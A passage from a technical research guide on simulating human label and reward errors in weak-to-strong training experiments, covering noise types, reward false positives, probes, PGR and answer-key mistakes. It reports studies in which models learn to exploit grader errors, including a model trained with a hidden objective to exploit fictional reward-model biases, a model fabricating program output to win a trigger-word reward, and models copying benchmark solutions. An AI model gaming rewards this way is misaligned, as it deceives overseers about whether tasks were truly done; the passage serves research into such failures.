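How the datasets were built probably matters as well. A random flip changes the label of an image that belongs to one of the tested categories, so it contradicts the correct labels on similar images. The web pictures mostly showed things outside the list of categories. A network could learn to give an unlisted beetle the name of a listed one without lowering its test score, because the test contained no pictures of the unlisted beetle. Human errors in seed data would normally concern the same kinds of question that the student later has to answer.

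The web errors were also harder to correct. When networks were trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues' method for handling noisy labels raised accuracy from 58.3% to 70.9% with random flips, but only from 64.9% to 67.0% with web errors. Random flips therefore did more harm than web errors under ordinary training, but less under their method.

### Why the rankings disagree

Whether the student had clean labels explains most of the conflict between Robinson and colleagues' result and that of Burns and colleagues. Predictable errors are a problem when the student has no clean labels, because it has no evidence that they are errors, but they are an advantage when it has some, because a few clean examples can correct a whole pattern at once.

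In one of the robot study's experiments, having some clean data helped a lot. The team shifted the recorded joint positions in some demonstrations by fixed amounts, as happens when a robot's sensors are badly calibrated, and tested each policy 30 times on inserting a test tube into a rack.

| Demonstrations | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100 clean | 63.3% |
| 25 clean, 75 with shifts that don't cancel out | 66.7% |
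| 100 with shifts that don't cancel out | 26.7% |
| 100 with shifts that average to zero | 20.0% |

A quarter of the demonstrations was enough to make up for errors in all the rest. In the last row, the errors cancelled out across the dataset and still did as much damage as the biased ones, because each batch had its own constant shift and none matched the robot in the test. (These errors were in what the robot sensed and not in the actions it had to imitate, so the parallel with wrong labels is loose.)

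Similarity between the right and wrong answers can make label errors either more or less harmful. A network that starts from scratch has to learn what vehicles look like before it can tell a truck from an automobile, and a truck labeled "automobile" still helps with that. A pretrained model can already tell the broad categories apart and only has to learn the fine distinctions, which confusable labels get wrong. This fits Khan and Misri's result, where the student was pretrained and confusable errors did twice the harm. It also fits the Mini-ImageNet results, since the fine-tuned network had already learned those 100 categories from clean labels in the full ImageNet dataset. The Stanford Cars results fit less well, because web errors were much less harmful there even after pretraining. General pretraining may have taught the network little about telling car models apart, leaving it close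 to starting from scratch on that task.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with paid workers, however, their labels did more harm than a randomised copy with the same confusions between categories, so resemblance between categories can't be the whole explanation. The workers' mistakes fell on particular kinds of picture that also appeared in the test, and the student had no clean labels to correct them.

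A typical weak-to-strong experiment has a pretrained student, no clean labels in training, and test questions of the same kind as the mislabelled ones. The studies that found random errors more harmful each differ from this in at least one way, so they provide only limited evidence about how cautious a stand-in for human error is. How much each difference contributes to their results is still unknown. Repeating the experiment with six sets of labels, once with a hundred clean labels added and once with a student that starts from scratch, would help separate the effects of clean data and pretraining.

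## When the seed data train a reward or start repeated rounds

In most of the experiments so far, the student imitated its seed labels. In *reinforcement learning*, the student writes its own answers, a *reward* scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a program, such as software tests, or from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's judgements to predict which answers they would approve. With a reward model, those judgements are the seed data, and errors in them reach the student through the scores.

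A file of 10,000 corrupted labels is enough to train a student by imitation, but in reinforcement learning the student writes new answers that nobody has labelled. The experimenter needs either a corruption rule that can score any answer or a reward model trained on corrupted seed data. The reward model also learns by imitating labels, so random flips tend to average out while systematic errors remain. The main student then searches for answers that the reward model scores highly.

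### A reward that is wrong on 1% of answers

Suppose a student writes 200 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. On 1% of the answers it might write, the reward gives a wrong answer a top score. The chance that the 200 include at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} = 0.87$$

If the wrong answers outscore every correct answer, the student keeps a wrong answer 87% of the time. The rate would be 10% with 10 samples and 99% with 500. If the student then trains on the answers it kept, an error that was rare in its output can become its usual behaviour.

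Many rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, so undeserved top scores tie with deserved ones. If the student picks at random among the accepted answers, the number of samples hardly matters. The result depends on how often the student gets the question right:

| Share of the student's answers that are correct | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% |
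| 0.1% | 91% |

The same reward is fairly reliable on easy questions and nearly useless on the hardest ones.

A wrong answer that the reward accepts is a *false positive*, and a correct answer that it rejects is a *false negative*. False negatives do little harm in this example, because if one correct answer scores badly, the student can usually keep another correct one.

### Redrawn and fixed errors

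Suppose the reward makes its 1% of errors at random. As with label flips, the experimenter can redraw the errors or keep them fixed.

With redrawn errors, the program draws a new random number each time it scores an answer. Scoring each of the 200 answers five times and taking the majority verdict cuts the chance of a false positive from 1% to about 0.001%. Training also does some of this averaging, because the student writes similar answers many times and each one gets a new score.

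With fixed errors, the program calculates the random number from the text of the answer, so the same answer always gets the same score, and scoring it again doesn't remove the error. A student that tries many answers to one question can find those that score too highly by chance and learn to repeat them.

| Error in the reward | Does rescoring remove it? | What the student can exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
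| Redrawn at each query | Yes | Nothing lasting |
| Fixed per answer, placed at random | No | Particular answers to particular questions |
| Fixed, triggered by a feature such as tone | No | The feature, on new questions too |

(The middle row applies mainly to short answers, such as a number. Changing one word of an essay draws a new error, so errors average out over different versions of the same essay.)

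*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case of a fixed human error. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Other viewers of the same videos would probably have made the same mistake.

Model graders make both kinds of error. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan research experiments. The grader was the same model as the student, and a stronger model supplied expert scores for comparison. The expert score rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps. The peak gain was only 8% of the gain from training directly on expert scores in the story task, and 39% in the research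 task. In other runs, Ye and Benton averaged several gradings of each answer, which reduced the scores' variance and brought them closer to the expert's. The students still learned to exploit the grader, presumably because averaging left its fixed errors in place.

### R, R* and a model that can predict the difference

Anthropic uses two rewards to describe the problem. The true reward, $R^*$, reflects whether an answer is correct. Training uses a proxy, $R$, such as whether fallible annotators would judge the answer correct. If both rewards are scored 0 or 1, $R - R^*$ is 1 for a false positive and −1 for a false negative.

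The difference may do little harm unless the student can predict it and learn to exploit it.

The testbed that Anthropic proposes for this case has four steps, with $M$ for the student:

1. Deliberately introduce systematic errors into $R^*$ to get the training signal $R$.
2. Make sure that $M$ understands those errors, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) that explains some of them.
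3. Train $M$ on $R$, possibly after applying an oversight technique. The technique might add a debate between models to the reward, or restrict training to cases where $R$ is very likely to be right.
4. Score $M$ with $R^*$.

In the science example, $R$ could accept any answer that is right or sounds confident, and the system prompt would explain that the graders trust a confident tone.

The second step is the main difference from an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment, which leaves it to chance whether the student can recognise its supervisor's mistakes. This step resembles the test in which Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into the question, but it's less extreme because the student learns about a tendency and must still work out where it applies. Training a second copy without the explanation would show how much of the damage depends on it. But a student may treat the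 explanation as an instruction to sound confident, which is different from working out the graders' habits and deciding to exploit them.

### Fifty-two fictional biases

A student can exploit a grader's errors after only reading about them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt a model that Anthropic had created with a hidden objective for teams of investigators to try to discover. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic documents about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that end with film recommendations.

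Sheshadri and colleagues then used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better-scoring one. For each prompt, they paired the two responses that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest. This training covered 46 of the biases. They held out five others and removed every example where one of those was relevant.

The model also came to exploit the held-out biases more often, although it had only read about them. A version that simply imitated high-scoring responses generalised worse to those biases.

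A student may therefore learn to exploit errors beyond those in the seed data. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of human biases, and rewarding a few of them might teach a model to look for the rest. But the researchers built this model to behave that way. They used special prompts to produce biased responses for training, and they tested the model on questions chosen to suit each bias. The result shows that such generalisation is possible, but not how often ordinary training causes it.

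### What random noise should do

Most experiments on reward errors use mathematics or programming, where a checker can supply the true reward. A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this method when the checker errs at random. Let $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ be the chance that it rejects a correct answer and $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On average, a correct answer earns $1-\delta_{\text{FN}}$ and a wrong one earns $\delta_{\text{FP}}$, so the advantage of being correct is

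$$J = 1 - \delta_{\text{FN}} - \delta_{\text{FP}}$$

This is the factor $1-a-b$ that appeared with one-sided label errors. If $p$ is the share of the student's answers that are wrong, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. When $J$ is zero, the student drifts, and when $J$ is negative, the student gets worse. The theory therefore predicts that noise with a positive $J$ slows learning but doesn't change the final result.

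Flipping 40% of rewards in both directions gives $J = 0.2$. When half of the student's answers are wrong, $\sigma(p)$ is the same with and without the flips, so the student learns at a fifth of its clean speed. The slowdown gets worse later in training, because the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ with clean rewards but only $1/t$ with any false negatives. A run with a fixed budget can therefore finish well short of the clean score, even if unlimited training would reach it.

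The theory also assumes that the student sometimes gets the question right. If it never does, training has no correct answer to reinforce.

### What random noise did

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in such rewards. Their results from Lv and colleagues, Plesner and colleagues, El Mansouri and colleagues, and Zhu and Kang seem at first to contradict one another:

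| Study | Error in the reward | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lv and colleagues | Inverted for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards |
| Lv and colleagues | Inverted for 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
| Plesner and colleagues | Flipped for whole groups of answers, up to 15% | Best score within 2 points of the clean run |
| Plesner and colleagues | Flipped for 10% of individual answers | 3.0 to 4.7 points lost |
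| El Mansouri and colleagues | Flipped at random, fixed training budget | 0.2 to 30.7 points lost |
| Zhu and Kang | Answer key contains the model's own wrong answers | 1.5 points lost at 10% wrong, 9.8 at 100% |

In the first row, Qwen2.5-7B started at only 4.8%, so it learned nearly as much as it did with clean rewards. Every wrong answer to an inverted question earned the reward. Presumably nothing in the questions showed which ones were inverted, so the 60% that were not inverted outweighed the rest.

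Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the conflict by distinguishing between kinds of noise. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers were mistakes the model already tended to make, so training reinforced them. El Mansouri and colleagues used random flips. They also fixed the number of training passes, penalised the student for moving away from its starting point, and omitted *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change the student. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

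The theory doesn't explain every result, though. Flipping 30% of rewards gives $J = 0.4$, which should only have slowed Llama down. On a programming task with $J = 0.3$, Rad and colleagues got a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards, although their theory predicts that two rewards with the same $J$ lead to the same endpoint.

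### Gains from a coin toss

Some students improve even when the reward contains no information about the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points. True rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced 74% of that gain.

The gains largely disappeared on a newer test, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason:

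- *Memorised problems.* According to Gupta and Joshi, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, whereas a Llama model completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards helped steadily, random ones made training unstable and inverted ones caused a rapid collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation, and identifies layers of the network involved in the switch.
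- *Less varied answers.* *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the student's answers are. Its experiments found gains in some non-Qwen models too, which memorisation by one model family can't explain.
- *Ability that was already there.* *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether a mathematics instruction came with the string, which suggests that random updates can strengthen behaviour that a prompt already brings out.

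Whichever explanation is right, a student's gain under corrupted rewards may not come from the correct part of the signal. An experimenter should therefore include a run with coin-toss rewards and, if possible, use problems written after the student's pretraining. If coin-toss rewards produce most of the gain, a high score with 20% of rewards flipped is little evidence that the student overcame the errors.

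### Delay, plateau or collapse

Systematic false positives can do far more damage than random noise. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker.

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar endpoint |
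| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar endpoint |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

The checker that rejected English answers shows why models can often learn despite false negatives. It rejected nearly everything at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models could then learn arithmetic.

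Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the trigger word "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A student that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly. To use the word "python", the student wrote a short program and made up its output, so the checker was rewarding it for not doing the sum.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. Suppose a student writes ten answers and two are correct. Subtracting the mean score of 0.2 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.4 gives each correct answer an advantage of 2 and each wrong one −0.5. A trigger that appears in five wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.5. If it appears in both correct answers and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is $(2 \times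 2 - 3 \times 0.5)/5 = 0.5$.

Triggers that were common before training usually caused collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative advantage tended to fade, because the student learned to avoid them along with other behaviour that led to wrong answers. Rare triggers with a positive advantage could still spread.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, one checker accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct one, while another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, because it pushed the student to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

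When training used the true checker once every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it every second step, and in most cases the student kept producing the trigger alongside its correct reasoning.

### False positives in software tests

False positives are less dangerous when the student can't easily cause more of them. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks from real projects. The student writes a *patch*, a code change meant to fix a reported problem, and hidden tests decide the reward.

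Both kinds of error were common. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, 26.1% were demonstrably wrong, usually because they broke something the tests didn't cover. Of the audited tasks, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on matched sets of 512 tasks, with three seeds per set. Removing or repairing tasks with false negatives raised scores on two held-out benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points compared with training on the original tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false positives then changed the scores by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between seeds.

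This seems to be the opposite of the arithmetic results, but the errors were different. A patch that happens to break untested code offers the student no obvious shortcut. When the student trained on the set without the added tests, its rate of false positives stayed at about 19% throughout training, measured as the share of its passing patches that those tests would have rejected on the tasks they covered.

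Some false negatives taught the student something irrelevant. One task asked for a warning message without specifying its wording, but the hidden test required an exact sentence. The student added a warning in all eight attempts in one group. The two attempts that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only that test, so training favoured the exact wording over the fix.

The runs don't prove that the false positives were harmless, because three quarters of them remained, training lasted only 80 steps, and the held-out tests also have false positives. Zhang and colleagues mention a concurrent project, Arctic-SWE, that reports a gain from stronger tests, though from single runs.

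### When outputs become the next seed data

In some training schemes, the student's answers become the seed data for another round. Random errors then tend to become rarer, because each student reproduces the majority pattern and drops the exceptions. Errors shared by most labels on one kind of question survive for the same reason and can become more common.

Suppose each new student takes the majority of five labels on similar questions, with errors that fall independently within each kind of question:

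| Labels | Wrong, kind A | Wrong, kind B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original seed data | 40% | 60% |
| After one round | 32% | 68% |
| After two rounds | 19% | 81% |
| After three rounds | 5% | 95% |

If the two kinds are equally common, the overall error rate is 50% in every row, even as the students become nearly perfect on one kind and nearly always wrong on the other.

A similar process can happen within one training run when a student answers each question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. Early on, the resulting rewards can be accurate even when most majority answers are wrong. In an experiment by Zuo and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were. Most wrong answers differed from the majority answer, so they correctly earned no reward. As training makes a student's answers more alike,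 more of its wrong answers match a wrong majority answer and earn a reward. In a run by He and colleagues, about 80% of the rewards were accurate at first. Some 260 steps later only 48% were, although the student's rewards had kept rising.

New outside information can interrupt this process. Ye and Benton had the expert model grade the student's latest answers every few hundred steps and retrained the weaker grader on the expert's written critiques. On short stories, this recovered around 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings than direct training, and the whole gap with 3 times fewer gradings. Their expert supplied the reference scores, so by definition it made no systematic errors. To imitate human supervision, an experimenter would have to corrupt the new gradings in every round. If each round uses the same corruption rule, the student gets no new evidence about the mistakes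 it has learned to exploit.

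## Checking the corrupted data and the trained model

Two student models can get the same score for opposite reasons, so an experimenter has to measure more than the score. Some checks come before training, when a mistake in the seed data is still easy to fix.

### Matching the sets of labels

Comparing kinds of error requires the same error rate for each kind. Goswami and colleagues, for example, ran each of their four kinds of noise at 2%, 10% and 40%. The experimenter should compare the saved training file with the clean ground truth and count the mismatches in each class, instead of relying on the rate in the settings.

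Difficulty is harder to match, because random flips fall on easy and hard questions alike, while a weak model's errors fall mostly on hard ones. Burns and colleagues measured difficulty by training models of several sizes on correct labels and recording the smallest model that consistently got each held-out question right. An experimenter can use this method to sort the science questions into five levels, then place the random flips so that each class within each level has as many errors as it does in the weak model's labels.

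This control can be too similar to the weak model's errors. Suppose 1,200 of the weak model's 2,000 errors fall on the 2,000 hardest questions. The error rate there is 60%, so matched random flips will also make most of those labels wrong, and a student that can recognise a hard question will learn to get it wrong. The two sets would then give similar results, even though the weak model's errors did real damage. Making two controls is safer, one matched on class alone and one matched on both class and difficulty. If the weak labels do more harm than the first control but no more than the second, difficulty explains the extra harm.

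### Training a probe to find the wrong labels

A student can copy errors only if it can predict where they fall. The experimenter can test this by training a probe to predict from the question alone whether its label is wrong.

1. Run every seed question through the student before any fine-tuning and save its activations.
2. Mark each question 1 if its label is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Split the questions into five parts, keeping related questions together. Train the probe on four parts, predict the fifth, and repeat until every question has a prediction.
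4. Calculate the AUROC (the chance that the probe ranks a random wrong label above a random right one) separately for questions whose correct answer is "true" and those whose correct answer is "false".

Random flips should give an AUROC of about 0.5. With 1,000 flips among 5,000 questions in a class, the value would usually be between 0.48 and 0.52, so 0.6 suggests a bug in the code that made the flips. A simple rule, such as reversing the labels of the longest questions, should give a value near 1. Labels from a weaker model will probably give a value in between.

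Separating right answers from wrong ones prevents two misreadings. If all 2,000 errors are wrong answers marked "true", chosen at random, a probe on the whole dataset could reach 0.81 just by recognising wrong answers. The two-sided tone rule causes the opposite problem. It marks the 1,000 most confident wrong answers "true" and the 1,000 most hesitant right answers "false", so a confident tone suggests a bad label on a wrong answer but a good label on a right one. These signals cancel, and a linear probe scores about 0.5 on the whole dataset, even though it could score close to 1 within each class.

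A high AUROC doesn't mean that the student will copy the errors. If the student learns the more common label for each kind of question, it copies errors only where most labels are wrong. The relevant questions are therefore those that the probe gives more than a 50% chance of having a wrong label. If there are 1,500 of these and 1,200 do have wrong labels, a student that learned the same pattern would copy 1,200 errors and add 300 of its own, so it could score at most 85%. If no question is above 50%, the errors should average out with enough data, even if the AUROC is 0.7.

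The probe has an easier task than the student because it trains directly on the locations of the errors. But a linear probe can miss patterns that fine-tuning would find, so a stricter version fine-tunes a copy of the whole student to predict the flips. Either way, each student needs its own probe, since a larger model may represent a cue that a smaller one doesn't.

### Comparing the errors with people's

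If the corruption is meant to simulate people, its errors should fall on the questions that people get wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, the chance-corrected measure of overlap described earlier, and used it to compare sixteen image networks with people on altered pictures. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks' errors overlapped with people's at a rate close to chance. The networks' errors also overlapped with each other more than people's errors did. Even an accurate image network of that generation would have been a poor substitute for a human labeller.

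Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret the measure as a rate of copying. If two labellers are equally accurate, their consistency is the share of questions on which one would need to copy the other's result, meaning whether the other was right or wrong, while answering the rest independently. For example, a consistency of 0.375 between people and an equally accurate weak model is what you would see if the model copied people's results on three questions out of eight.

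That interpretation fails when people and the corrupted labels differ in accuracy. If people get 95% of the questions right and the labels are 80% right, consistency can't exceed 0.35, even if the labels contain every human error. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing questions so that people get half of them right. The interpretation then holds whatever the other labeller's accuracy. For the science questions, this means oversampling the ones people find hard.

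The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 questions, and wider for labellers who were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When they re-examined two popular benchmarks that compare vision models with people, many of the differences between models were not statistically significant. An experimenter with human answers to 500 questions can get an interval by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing 500 of those questions with replacement, recalculating the consistency, and repeating this a thousand times. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend showing the questions to each person in a different random order. Otherwise people who tire towards the end will make mistakes on the same questions, and their errors will look more alike than they are.

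### Two students with the same score

After training, the most informative check is how often the student repeats the supervisor's errors on held-out questions. This requires the supervisor's labels for those questions, which Burns and colleagues saved for this purpose. If the experimenter corrupted the seed data with a rule, applying the same rule to the held-out set produces these labels.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The seed labels follow the two-sided tone rule and are 80% right. The experimenter trains three copies of the same model. Student A trains on answers that a program has rewritten in a neutral tone, Student B trains on the original answers, and the third copy trains on clean labels. The supervisor is right on 1,600 of 2,000 held-out questions and wrong on 400.

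| | Student A | Student B | Clean-trained copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct where the supervisor is right | 1,340 of 1,600 | 1,560 of 1,600 | 1,460 of 1,600 |
| Correct where the supervisor is wrong | 340 of 400 | 120 of 400 | 340 of 400 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 90% |
| Share of the supervisor's errors repeated | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 70% | 92% | 76% |

Both students have a PGR of 0.4. Student A repeats no more of the supervisor's errors than the clean-trained copy, so it probably inherited none of them. It loses its points on questions the supervisor got right, because without the tone, the wrong labels act as random noise and make it worse at the task in general. Student B learned to follow tone. It repeats 280 of the supervisor's errors, 220 more than the clean-trained copy, but reaches the same PGR as Student A by getting nearly everything else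 right.

Many papers report overall agreement without splitting it. On two-choice questions, a little algebra recovers part of the split. If the supervisor is wrong on a share $e$ of the questions and the student repeats a share $c$ of those errors, then

$$\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} = ec - e(1-c) = e(2c-1)$$

Agreement is therefore higher than accuracy exactly when the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors. For Student B, agreement exceeds accuracy by $0.2 \times 0.4$, or 8 points. Burns and colleagues found that the auxiliary confidence loss reduced agreement mainly where the supervisor was wrong, and that in a few settings agreement fell below the student's accuracy. If the task in those settings had two choices, the student must have repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

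The same split on the training questions helps distinguish memorising from learning a rule. A student that reproduces 90% of the wrong labels on the training questions but only 15% on new questions has memorised them one by one. If it reproduces most of them on both sets, it has learned a rule. Some difference is normal, since Goel and colleagues found that their students reverted to their original tendencies more often on unseen questions. With random flips, the experimenter can draw new flips for the held-out set, and a student with 84% accuracy should match about 16% of the flipped labels by chance.

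### Following accuracy through training

Saving the student at about twenty points in training lets us plot how clean accuracy and the share of repeated errors change, which the final score doesn't show. Student B might reach 87% accuracy early on while repeating 40% of the supervisor's errors, then fall to 84% as that share climbs to 70%. This pattern indicates imitation, and Burns and colleagues saw it with weak-model labels. If accuracy falls while the share of repeated errors stays near chance, it is more likely that the student is memorising individual labels or that training has become unstable.

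Reporting the highest point on the curve is unfair, because finding it requires clean answers. That point is also slightly too high, as Burns and colleagues note of their own curves, because each measurement includes some luck. For example, an accuracy of 84% measured on 2,000 questions has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

### Changing the amount of data and the error rate

More data should help a student that is averaging over noise, but not one that is learning the wrong rule. To test this, the experimenter keeps the error rate at 20% and changes the number of seed labels. The clean-trained copy needs retraining at every size, because it improves with more data too. Continuing the invented example:

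| Seed labels | Clean-trained copy | Student A | Student B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 84% | 75% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| 40,000 | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Student A's distance from the clean-trained copy shrinks from 9 points to 2, while Student B's grows from 3 points to 10. An experiment with only 2,500 labels would have favoured Student B. (If there are no extra labels to add, training on a quarter and a half of the existing ones shows the same trend.)

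We can also use the averaging argument to estimate roughly how large Student A's loss should be. A set of 10,000 labels with 20% flipped at random is about as useful for training as 3,600 clean labels, so a copy trained on 3,600 clean labels should score about as well as Student A. If the copy scores much better, something other than random noise is hurting Student A.

Raising the error rate gives a different clue. Suppose a misconception affects 3,000 of the 10,000 questions, and the experimenter raises the share of wrong labels among them in steps:

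| Wrong labels among the 3,000 | Overall error rate | Score of a student that detects the pattern and has enough data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6% | 100% |
| 40% | 12% | 100% |
| 60% | 18% | 70% |
| 80% | 24% | 70% |

Symmetric random flips wouldn't cause such a drop until the error rate reached 50%, so a sudden drop at a much lower rate suggests that the student has learned to identify a group of questions where most labels are wrong. With real students, the drop will be more gradual than this.

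### Repeating the runs

Chance affects which labels a random generator flips, how the weak supervisor turns out and the order of the student's training data. One model in an earlier example scored from 27.2% to 95.7% with the same share of flipped labels. Yuan and colleagues have a benchmark in which language models try to improve training data, some of it deliberately corrupted. They run every combination three times and report the mean and standard deviation.

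Three runs can detect only large effects. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 2.4 points. With ten runs each, it falls to 1.3. Each run should use new random flips, since otherwise the result may depend on one unusual set of flips. It's better to calculate PGR from the average scores than to average the PGRs, because a single run with a small gap between supervisor and ceiling can produce an extreme PGR that dominates the average.

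### How clean answers leak into training

Choosing the learning rate or the stopping point by clean accuracy leaks clean answers into training. This raises the score and distorts comparisons between methods. Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, stopping by clean answers instead of weak labels raised PGR by about 0.15 with plain fine-tuning but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss. Stopping both methods by clean answers would therefore understate the advantage of the confidence loss.

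The remedy is to make every choice on a validation set with the same corruption as the seed data, and to score against clean answers only once, at the end. Goswami and colleagues deliberately did little tuning, partly because in practice nobody knows where the label errors are. Yuan and colleagues do give their models clean test scores as feedback, for up to 20 rounds, but they hide which examples they corrupted and keep a second test, on different data, secret until the end. An experiment that allows clean feedback needs at least these two safeguards.

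Answers can also reach the student before the experiment starts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the programming benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A student with access to the answers could get a high PGR without overcoming the errors in its seed labels.

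### A baseline for labels made by a rule

When a rule generates the labels, the baseline for PGR is the accuracy of those labels. A researcher who uses a small model's score instead can get almost any PGR, depending on the model chosen. In the invented example, the labels are 80% accurate and both students have a PGR of 0.4. If the baseline were a small model's score of 70%, both would have a PGR of 0.7.

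The experimenter should measure the rule's accuracy on the held-out questions rather than assume it matches the rule's accuracy on the seed data. If the held-out set contains more wrong answers written in a confident tone, a rule with a fixed cut-off for confidence will make more errors there.

### Mistakes in the answer key

All of these checks rely on clean answers that may themselves be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that popular test sets contain at least 3.3% wrong labels. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets, then asked five online workers to check each label selected for review. For ImageNet, this gave an error rate of about 6%. Experts then examined a sample that included images the algorithm hadn't flagged, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%.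 Among the unflagged images with problems, more than half fit more than one label.

Most of these mistakes were systematic, and large models had learned them. On the ImageNet pictures whose labels the workers could correct, the large network NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The mistakes were too few to change the ranking on the full test set, but Northcutt and colleagues calculate that moderately higher error rates would change it. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a strong ceiling that has learned the key's mistakes will look better than it is.

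Even random mistakes in the key can distort a comparison between kinds of error. Suppose a random 5% of the key is wrong in both the seed data and the held-out set. If the student's true accuracy is 84% and the ceiling's is 90%, they score 80.6% and 86% against the faulty key.

| Supervisor | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | True PGR | Measured PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 80% | 77% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
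| Random flips of 20% of the key | 77% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.10 |

When a weak model supplies the labels, mistakes in the answer key move all three scores used to compute PGR towards 50% in the same proportion, so PGR doesn't change. Flipped labels, however, inherit the key's mistakes, and scoring against the same key counts those mistakes as correct. The supervisor then looks better than it is, and most of the student's measured gain disappears.

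Answer keys for newer and harder tasks can be much worse. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a separate review with five software engineers per task put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details not given in the task, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

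By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks, perhaps through incomplete fixes or copied solutions.

Before corrupting any labels, an experimenter can check a few hundred answers in the answer key by hand. Half should be a random sample, which gives an estimate of the key's error rate. The other half should be questions where a clean-trained model confidently disagrees with the key, since mistakes are more common there. In the expert review of ImageNet, flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have a wrong label as unflagged ones. Corrections made at this stage carry over to the seed labels, the strong ceiling and the final scores.

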